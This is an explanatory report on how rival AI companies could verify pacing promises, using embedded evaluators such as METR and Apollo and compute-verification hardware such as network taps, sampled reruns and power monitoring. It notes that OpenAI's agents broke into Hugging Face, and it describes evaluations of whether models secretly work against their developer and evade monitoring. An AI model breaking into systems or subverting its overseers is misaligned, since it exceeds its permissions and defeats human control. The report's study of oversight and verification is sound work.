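METR doesn't appear to have published anything under the new terms yet. The November assessment came out three weeks after those terms began, but it was separate from the embedded evaluators and had started well before them, according to a post by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that ETV Bharat reproduces.

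Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

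The consultancy Accenture has a larger budget than any of the other outside evaluators. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and try to make them misbehave. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

### OpenAI's four assessors

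On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. It will assess four claims:

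1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, on the Russian site The Geek, noted that nobody had given a start date. Even if Apollo started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run to mid-March 2027.

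METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehavior that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, and it also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will examine gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

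OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude. This improves on an earlier pilot. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

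The rule is stricter for what Apollo learns from talking with employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run began a month before the agreed date. If OpenAI doesn't confirm this and Apollo finds no other proof, rivals will read at most that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. They couldn't conclude much from that, because an honest company might also refuse in order to protect a trade secret.

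### How the agreements compare with the September pledge

In September both companies promised evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has come close to this with METR, but OpenAI has not.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Four claims about subversion |
| Systems | Roughly those of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
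| Talking to staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
| Publishing | Without approval; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports; redaction of confidential information, with an explanation of its effect |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several critics of OpenAI's terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him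 and two other safety employees, so he isn't neutral, but the published terms support his main point.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It also calls this a first phase. A narrow pilot is a reasonable way to start, and Apollo could well learn more about subversion in four months than a general team would. But an evaluator studying subversion has no particular reason to check when a training run started, and a rival would learn nothing about that from either report.

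### The White House Accord

OpenAI presents its agreements as part of its commitments to the US government. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) The signatories agreed to four layers of control, most of whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

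- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** makes sure these controls work.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses the same thing from outside.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

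CNA reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed the internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to have met to review compliance.

Nearly everything else is voluntary. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also provides no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company picks its own. The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Amodei told reporters that the agreement was just "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's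 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

For a pact on pacing, the Accord has two larger gaps. None of its four layers limits how much a company trains or when it releases a model, so an auditor could do everything the Accord describes without checking any promise between rivals. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, and none of the layers requires publication. Rivals should be able to see by January whether each company has named an auditor, but a company could meet that deadline by hiring a firm that never publishes its findings.

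### Which promises an embedded evaluator could check

Training dates are probably the easiest thing for these evaluators to check. METR's November assessment covered three unreleased Claude models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months their training ended: July, August to September, and September to October. Rivals could not have seen these runs from outside. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from that assessment but left the months in, so it apparently doesn't regard them as very sensitive. An evaluator like METR could also confirm when a run started, including the one Anthropic has postponed to January. The companies would have to agree on what counts as a start, since engineers test a design in small runs before the large one.

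An evaluator could also check a compute cap without revealing how much compute a company used. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and published its conclusion that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. Confirming only that no run exceeded the cap would reveal even less. Similarly, the scanner at the Soviet missile factory identified the missile without anyone opening the container.

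Internal use is harder to check because the evaluator has to judge what the work was for. METR saw how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents over time, and Apollo will examine OpenAI's internal use for its third claim. Checking Anthropic's 14-day wait would also require a log of the individual jobs.

Evaluators have corrected a company's account of its own test results. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show it.

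The second case matters more to rivals, because it concerns the doubling of research speed that Anthropic uses as a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both, calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A competitor reading the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than Anthropic itself did, even though the public statement wasn't false.

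Evaluators working inside the companies can also check staffing promises. METR had Anthropic's headcount figures and information on which staff had contributed to progress, so it has already seen some of the records needed to confirm Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work. Checking promises about the security of model weights would need other specialists, since the assignments announced so far mostly concern how models behave.

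### What the rival gets to read

Rivals see very little of the evidence. METR's full assessment of Anthropic's research was about 100 pages long, as Mowshowitz notes, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic says it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, so the redactions are meant to keep information from rivals.

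Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, objects to relying on evaluators' conclusions alone. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that talk of verifying pacing commitments is premature, because scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Outsiders who can't see the evidence would have to trust an evaluator's judgement on a question that experts dispute.

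Her argument is convincing for claims about how dangerous a model is. It is much weaker for promises about dates, job logs or numbers of chips, because an evaluator can check these facts without any science of risk. Companies that want a third party to check their promises should therefore prefer promises about such facts. An evaluator's bare conclusion about one of these promises is close to the yes-or-no report that Coe and Vaynman suggest for arms control, and it reaches every rival at the same time.

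Rivals still need to know how good the evaluator is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its competitor has broken a promise, and an evaluator then reports finding no breach. The chance falls to 5% if the evaluator catches 80% of breaches, but only to 15% if it catches 30%. The details of the evaluator's work would be a rival's best evidence of how many breaches it catches, but many of these details are confidential. The companies could partly solve this by agreeing on the evaluator's method and publishing it, even if the results stay private.

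Conclusions also take time to appear. METR began its work on Anthropic's research speed on 12 August and published it 85 days later. That would be just fast enough in the earlier example with d = 0.9, where a promise fails if the rival takes four months to react. A four-month assessment published only at the end would reveal a breach in its first weeks too late. A pact should therefore let evaluators report a breach as soon as they confirm it.

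### Who chooses the examiner

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to catch dangerous behavior in time. Anthropic concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. One difference that matters a great deal to rivals is that evaluators at AI companies work by invitation, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or decide which records they see, and its regulator can order it to change. OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property, and no authority could overrule it.

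The companies have some reason to be careful, because an evaluator that knows the secrets of several rivals is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it called both near-misses. The METR team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work.

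A company also takes a risk if it sets bad terms or withdraws good ones. If Anthropic ended METR's access next spring, the decision would be public, as it was when a government expelled inspectors. Open-ended access is therefore more useful to rivals than a fixed term. Rivals will learn nothing from Apollo's departure after its four months, because both sides agreed to it beforehand. A pact could also set the terms of access, so that no member could narrow them later without breaking its promise.

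Evaluators may also have financial conflicts of interest. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture seems to fail this test. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two companies also have a business partnership in which Accenture will train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and sell services built around it. Accenture's evaluators may be honest, but a harsh report on Claude would damage a product their employer sells. Goodfire's position is also awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more useful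 on its own, which Mowshowitz counts in its favor.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access and tokens. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The best evidence against this concern is that METR publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports in one year. But METR can do this work only while companies keep inviting it, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. Rivals could reduce both problems by paying into a common fund and choosing the evaluator together. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle hold both to the same standard.

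### What six people can cover

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with employee-level access also face the same large volume of documents as employees, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, but he regards it as a pilot.

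Six evaluators can't vouch for a whole company, but they don't need to if the promise is narrow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The assessment still produced findings that no outsider could have reached.

For a narrow promise, evaluators can also check a random sample. Suppose Anthropic's staff use a new model in 2,000 jobs during a 14-day wait, and 20 of these break the rule. Evaluators who read 100 random jobs have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Reading only 25 gives them a 22% chance, which is enough to deter a breach in the earlier example where d = 0.9 and T − R = 2. If they recognise only half the violations they read, they need to read 50 jobs for the same 22% chance. One person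 could probably read that many in two weeks.

Employees can tell evaluators about failures the evaluators would otherwise miss. In the earlier whistleblower example, rivals had less than a 10% chance a month of learning about a failure that ten employees knew of. Telling a METR evaluator who works in the same office is easier than calling a journalist. If that tripled each employee's chance of reporting the failure, from 1% to 3% a month, the chance that at least one of the ten reported it would be 26% a month. The effect would be smaller at OpenAI, where Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list.

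Random sampling works only if the list of jobs is complete, and the company keeps the list. A company that planned to break its promise would leave those 20 jobs off the list. The evaluators could then read all of the remaining 1,980 and find nothing wrong, unless someone told them about the missing jobs or they could check the list against the machines that did the work.

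## Monitoring training from inside the data centre: technical proposals

To find jobs that a company leaves off its list, evaluators would need evidence from the machines that did the work. Researchers have proposed equipment that could collect this evidence on site and let a company prove a claim about its computing without revealing its model. Koopmanschap and Barten trace several of the main ideas to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model). These ideas include tracking every AI chip from the factory onwards and rerunning some of a company's declared work to see whether the results match. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that develops such equipment, dates the wider field to a 2020 paper that called for applying hardware security and cryptography to AI.

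### One scheme, step by step

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes one design in detail. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Cankaya wrote it for rival governments, but two companies could follow much the same steps with an outside auditor.

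1. **Declare the chips.** The company lists its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper notes that inspectors could start this almost immediately with current technology.
2. **Record the work.** A *network tap*, a device on the data cable, copies the traffic in and out of a group of machines. For each chunk of traffic it calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes completely if anything in the data changes, and from which nobody can work out the data. Only the hashes go to the auditor. The company keeps the data and a log of which job each chunk belongs to, and it can't rewrite these records later without the hashes failing to match.
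3. **Rerun a random sample.** The auditor picks some hashes, perhaps months later. The company feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre, which check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the results. Cankaya recommends three separate sets, one that the company trusts, one that the auditor trusts and one from a third party. Nothing leaves the room unless all three agree, and then the auditor learns only that the work passed or which hashes look suspicious.
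4. **Account for all the computing time.** The auditor adds up the computing that the logged jobs needed and compares it with what the declared chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a company could use this to prove that it had trained no model above a limit. It would show that none of its jobs belonged to such a run and that the jobs together used up its capacity.

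AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, because the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Cankaya argues that the company can solve this by recording the chip type, the exact model weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Of these, only the last changes from moment to moment.

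The design is easier to apply to serving customers than to training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model on its own, so a tap can monitor the modest traffic in and out of each group. A training run can spread over a whole data centre, and the traffic between its chips is far heavier. The auditor would have to treat the entire site as one group or find a way to sample that internal traffic.

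### How many jobs the auditor has to rerun

Suppose 1% of the logged work is false, and rerunning a false piece always exposes it. Rerunning 300 randomly chosen pieces then gives the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one false piece, whether the log contains a million pieces or a billion. If only 0.1% of the work is false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of catching any, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

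How small a share matters depends on what the company is hiding. By the earlier estimate, all of Colossus 2 would take about 54 hours to do 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could do 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If the company logs a secret run there as ordinary customer traffic, the chance of catching it falls quickly with the size of the run:

| Hidden run (FLOP) | Share of 90 days' work | Caught by 300 checks | Caught by 3,000 checks |
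|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.5% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.25% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.025% | 7% | 53% |
| 10²³ | 0.0025% | 0.7% | 7% |

A few hundred checks are therefore plenty for a cap on large training runs, but nearly useless for the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in one of the proposed international agreements.

Cankaya points out that an honest company can also fail a check because of a random memory error or a bug in the auditing software. If one in 1,000 honestly reported pieces fails for such a reason, 300 checks will produce at least one failure 26% of the time. Companies would have to agree in advance on how to investigate failures, because a company that cheated could blame faulty hardware.

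*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and reveal nothing else about it, might eventually replace the sealed computers. They take a lot of computing, but the auditor needs them for only a sample of the computations. Cankaya estimates that a company with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to make proofs, and that a day without a failure would then rule out, with 95% confidence, false reports on more than 0.028% of customer requests. For a model 100 times larger, the company would need about 1,000 chips. Both figures are extrapolations from one published measurement on a model with 13 billion parameters, and researchers have not yet worked out how to reproduce the chips' exact rounding inside the proofs.

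### Work that never reaches the log

Rerunning logged jobs can't reveal work the company left out of the log, so Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat undeclared work as a separate problem. The company could do that work in a data centre the auditor knows about or in one the auditor doesn't.

In a known data centre, the auditor has to look for computing time that the log doesn't explain, but an outsider doesn't know how close the chips could have come to full speed. The site with 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could do 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at full speed. Suppose its chips average 40% of that, and the company writes its log as if they averaged 30%. The log would then leave out 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, most of a 10²⁶ training run, even though every job in it was genuine. According to Baker and colleagues, working out how efficiently a given job could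 run is an unsolved research problem.

Several kinds of measurement could narrow this gap.

When chips train a model together, they compute and exchange results in step, which can make a site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how an auditor might look for this rhythm in a facility that claims to be serving customers rather than training. The operator might be able to hide the rhythm by filtering out the narrow band of frequencies that carries it.

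*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into the chip itself and compared it with recordings of declared work. This worked only when the recordings covered every kind of declared work. When they included training, the monitor could no longer detect training. An alarm showed only that the chip was doing something unlike its declared work, which might be harmless. A classifier from other researchers flagged all prompt processing, which is ordinary work. Power readings are more useful alongside reruns, because the auditor can then calculate how much electricity the declared jobs should have used.

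**Traffic between machines.** Machines training one model together must keep exchanging results, whereas machines running copies of a model for customers can work separately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on this traffic, using two machines with two GPUs each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while serving a text model averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second was enough for generating text, images and video but too low for training to finish in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so an honest company would need an exception for that.

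They also tried a training method designed to exchange results rarely. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take 28 hours to send at 1 megabyte a second. They conclude that the limit withstands basic attempts to get round it, but say their prototype "lacks realism in various ways". Better low-traffic training methods could weaken the limit further.

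According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers could add network taps to existing data centres, either at the boundary or on the internal network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps at the boundary, which would make it hard to get the results of hidden training out but wouldn't directly stop the training. Cankaya thinks defenders could keep secret channels, such as radio signals, below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a terabyte of model weights would take more than 250 years to send out. A researcher could still learn from a hidden experiment that a method works, and leave with that knowledge.

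Undeclared data centres are even harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to chips already under monitoring. However, they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because better algorithms will let smaller and smaller sites break a limit.

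Satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they say hiding 100,000 would be difficult and there is little research on concealment. A site with 100,000 could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

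### How much of this is ready

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could reveal violations without the others. They interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to defeat each layer. They assessed the layers for agreements between governments, so the last column adapts them to two American companies.

| Layer | Baker and colleagues' judgement | Between two companies |
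|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips, which record what the chips do | Most complete view, but unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing | Easier if both trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps that check traffic between chips | Could suit existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | One supplier might satisfy both |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns | Could suit existing chips; probably needs separate trusted computers | One auditor could run these computers |
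| Whistleblower programmes | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Staff move between companies, which may help |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and well established, but staff may lie | An embedded evaluator could hold them |
| National intelligence | Well established, but hard for others to check | Unavailable, since spying on a competitor is illegal |

They think cheats could probably get round the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

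In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart organise the tools around three policy goals:

- **Finding the chips.** Inspectors could count them now. Later, chips might confirm their own location through the time they take to answer signals from servers around the world.
- **Showing that known chips aren't doing a large training run.** This could combine activity logs, partial reruns, traffic limits, and a secure processor attached to each chip to monitor its work.
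- **Showing that a test result belongs to the right model.** The test would run in a protected part of the chip, which could confirm that the code and weights match the model in use.

According to a November 2024 paper, the vast majority of methods for monitoring training inside data centres needed years of research, although physical access could often be used instead. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that verifying rules on data-centre AI appeared possible "within a few years" with serious effort. One such verification scheme would need special hardware in each data centre and another data centre that both sides trust.

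Engineers had begun building pilots by 2026. Amodo says it is combining network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which makes the site more useful than a seller's demonstration. Amodo's post gives no results or costs for either project. Cankaya's target is for the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

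### What changes between companies in one country

Much of the difficulty in these designs comes from assuming that the cheater is a powerful government. Cankaya assumes that neither side can trust any chip the other has made, so the design includes three sets of computers and protection against radio signals. American companies already buy chips from the same suppliers and accept the same accounting firms, and a court can punish fraud. MIRI notes that some of the tools will be "overkill" for domestic regulation, because companies tend to be less willing than states to break the law. Two companies might reasonably skip the sealed room and let one auditor keep the hashes and rerun the sample.

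But companies might want to keep the sealed room even if they trust the auditor. Rerunning a training job requires its code and data, and the room limits what a careless or dishonest employee could take away.

Monitoring is also harder when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud company would have to allow taps on a network that carries other customers' traffic. Some cloud companies are also rivals of the developers they host. Google, for example, would host the equipment that checks Anthropic. But the cloud company's bills would give the auditor a second record of how many chips the developer used, and a developer that wanted to hide a run would need the cloud company's help or have to secretly rent chips elsewhere.

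The equipment would also have to work faster the longer an agreement lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that during a pause between the United States and China, compute would keep growing even while both sides complied, so a secret attempt to advance would take less time to reach the frontier at which development was paused. An agreement between companies would have the same problem if they kept buying chips to serve customers. If Colossus 2 doubled its capacity, it could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 27 hours.

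### Which promises the equipment would help to check

Rivals today have to estimate the size of a training run from the released model, and those estimates can be wrong by a factor of 4 to 6. Equipment on site could measure it much more reliably, and could also settle two other questions whose answers outsiders can hardly estimate at all.

| Question | What the equipment could confirm | What would stay open |
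|---|---|---|
| How large was the training run? | No run on the declared chips passed the cap | Undeclared chips; small post-training runs |
| Were the chips training or serving customers? | No large run took place before the agreed date | Whether small test runs count as a start |
| Which model was running? | Each logged job used a permitted model, and the tested model is the one in use | Whether the tests reveal the danger |

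All of these promises would still be Checkable with access, because the company has to let the equipment in. But the auditor's findings would depend less on what staff chose to show.

The record of which model was running would help most with Anthropic's 14-day wait. An auditor could confirm that no job used the new model outside the permitted work, as long as someone had defined that work. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the jobs inside the sealed room, but concedes that judging a job's purpose takes more than a fixed rule. The equipment could also confirm that a particular filter was running, but not that it was effective, and it could not check promises about safety staffing.

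Such monitoring would also miss most research plans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, few enough to fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could find all such clusters, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

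Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on certain research. Several need a government, such as search warrants and sting operations, but companies could adopt others. They could register research plans with an auditor, so that any unregistered project would be a breach. They could also have at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden work was under way. Scher thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat.

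A review of the code for every large training run may be the most useful of the 28 for rivals. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a company that had secretly developed a forbidden method would eventually want to use it on its largest cluster. An auditor who found an unfamiliar method in the code would know that someone had done the research, even if the experiments had left no trace.
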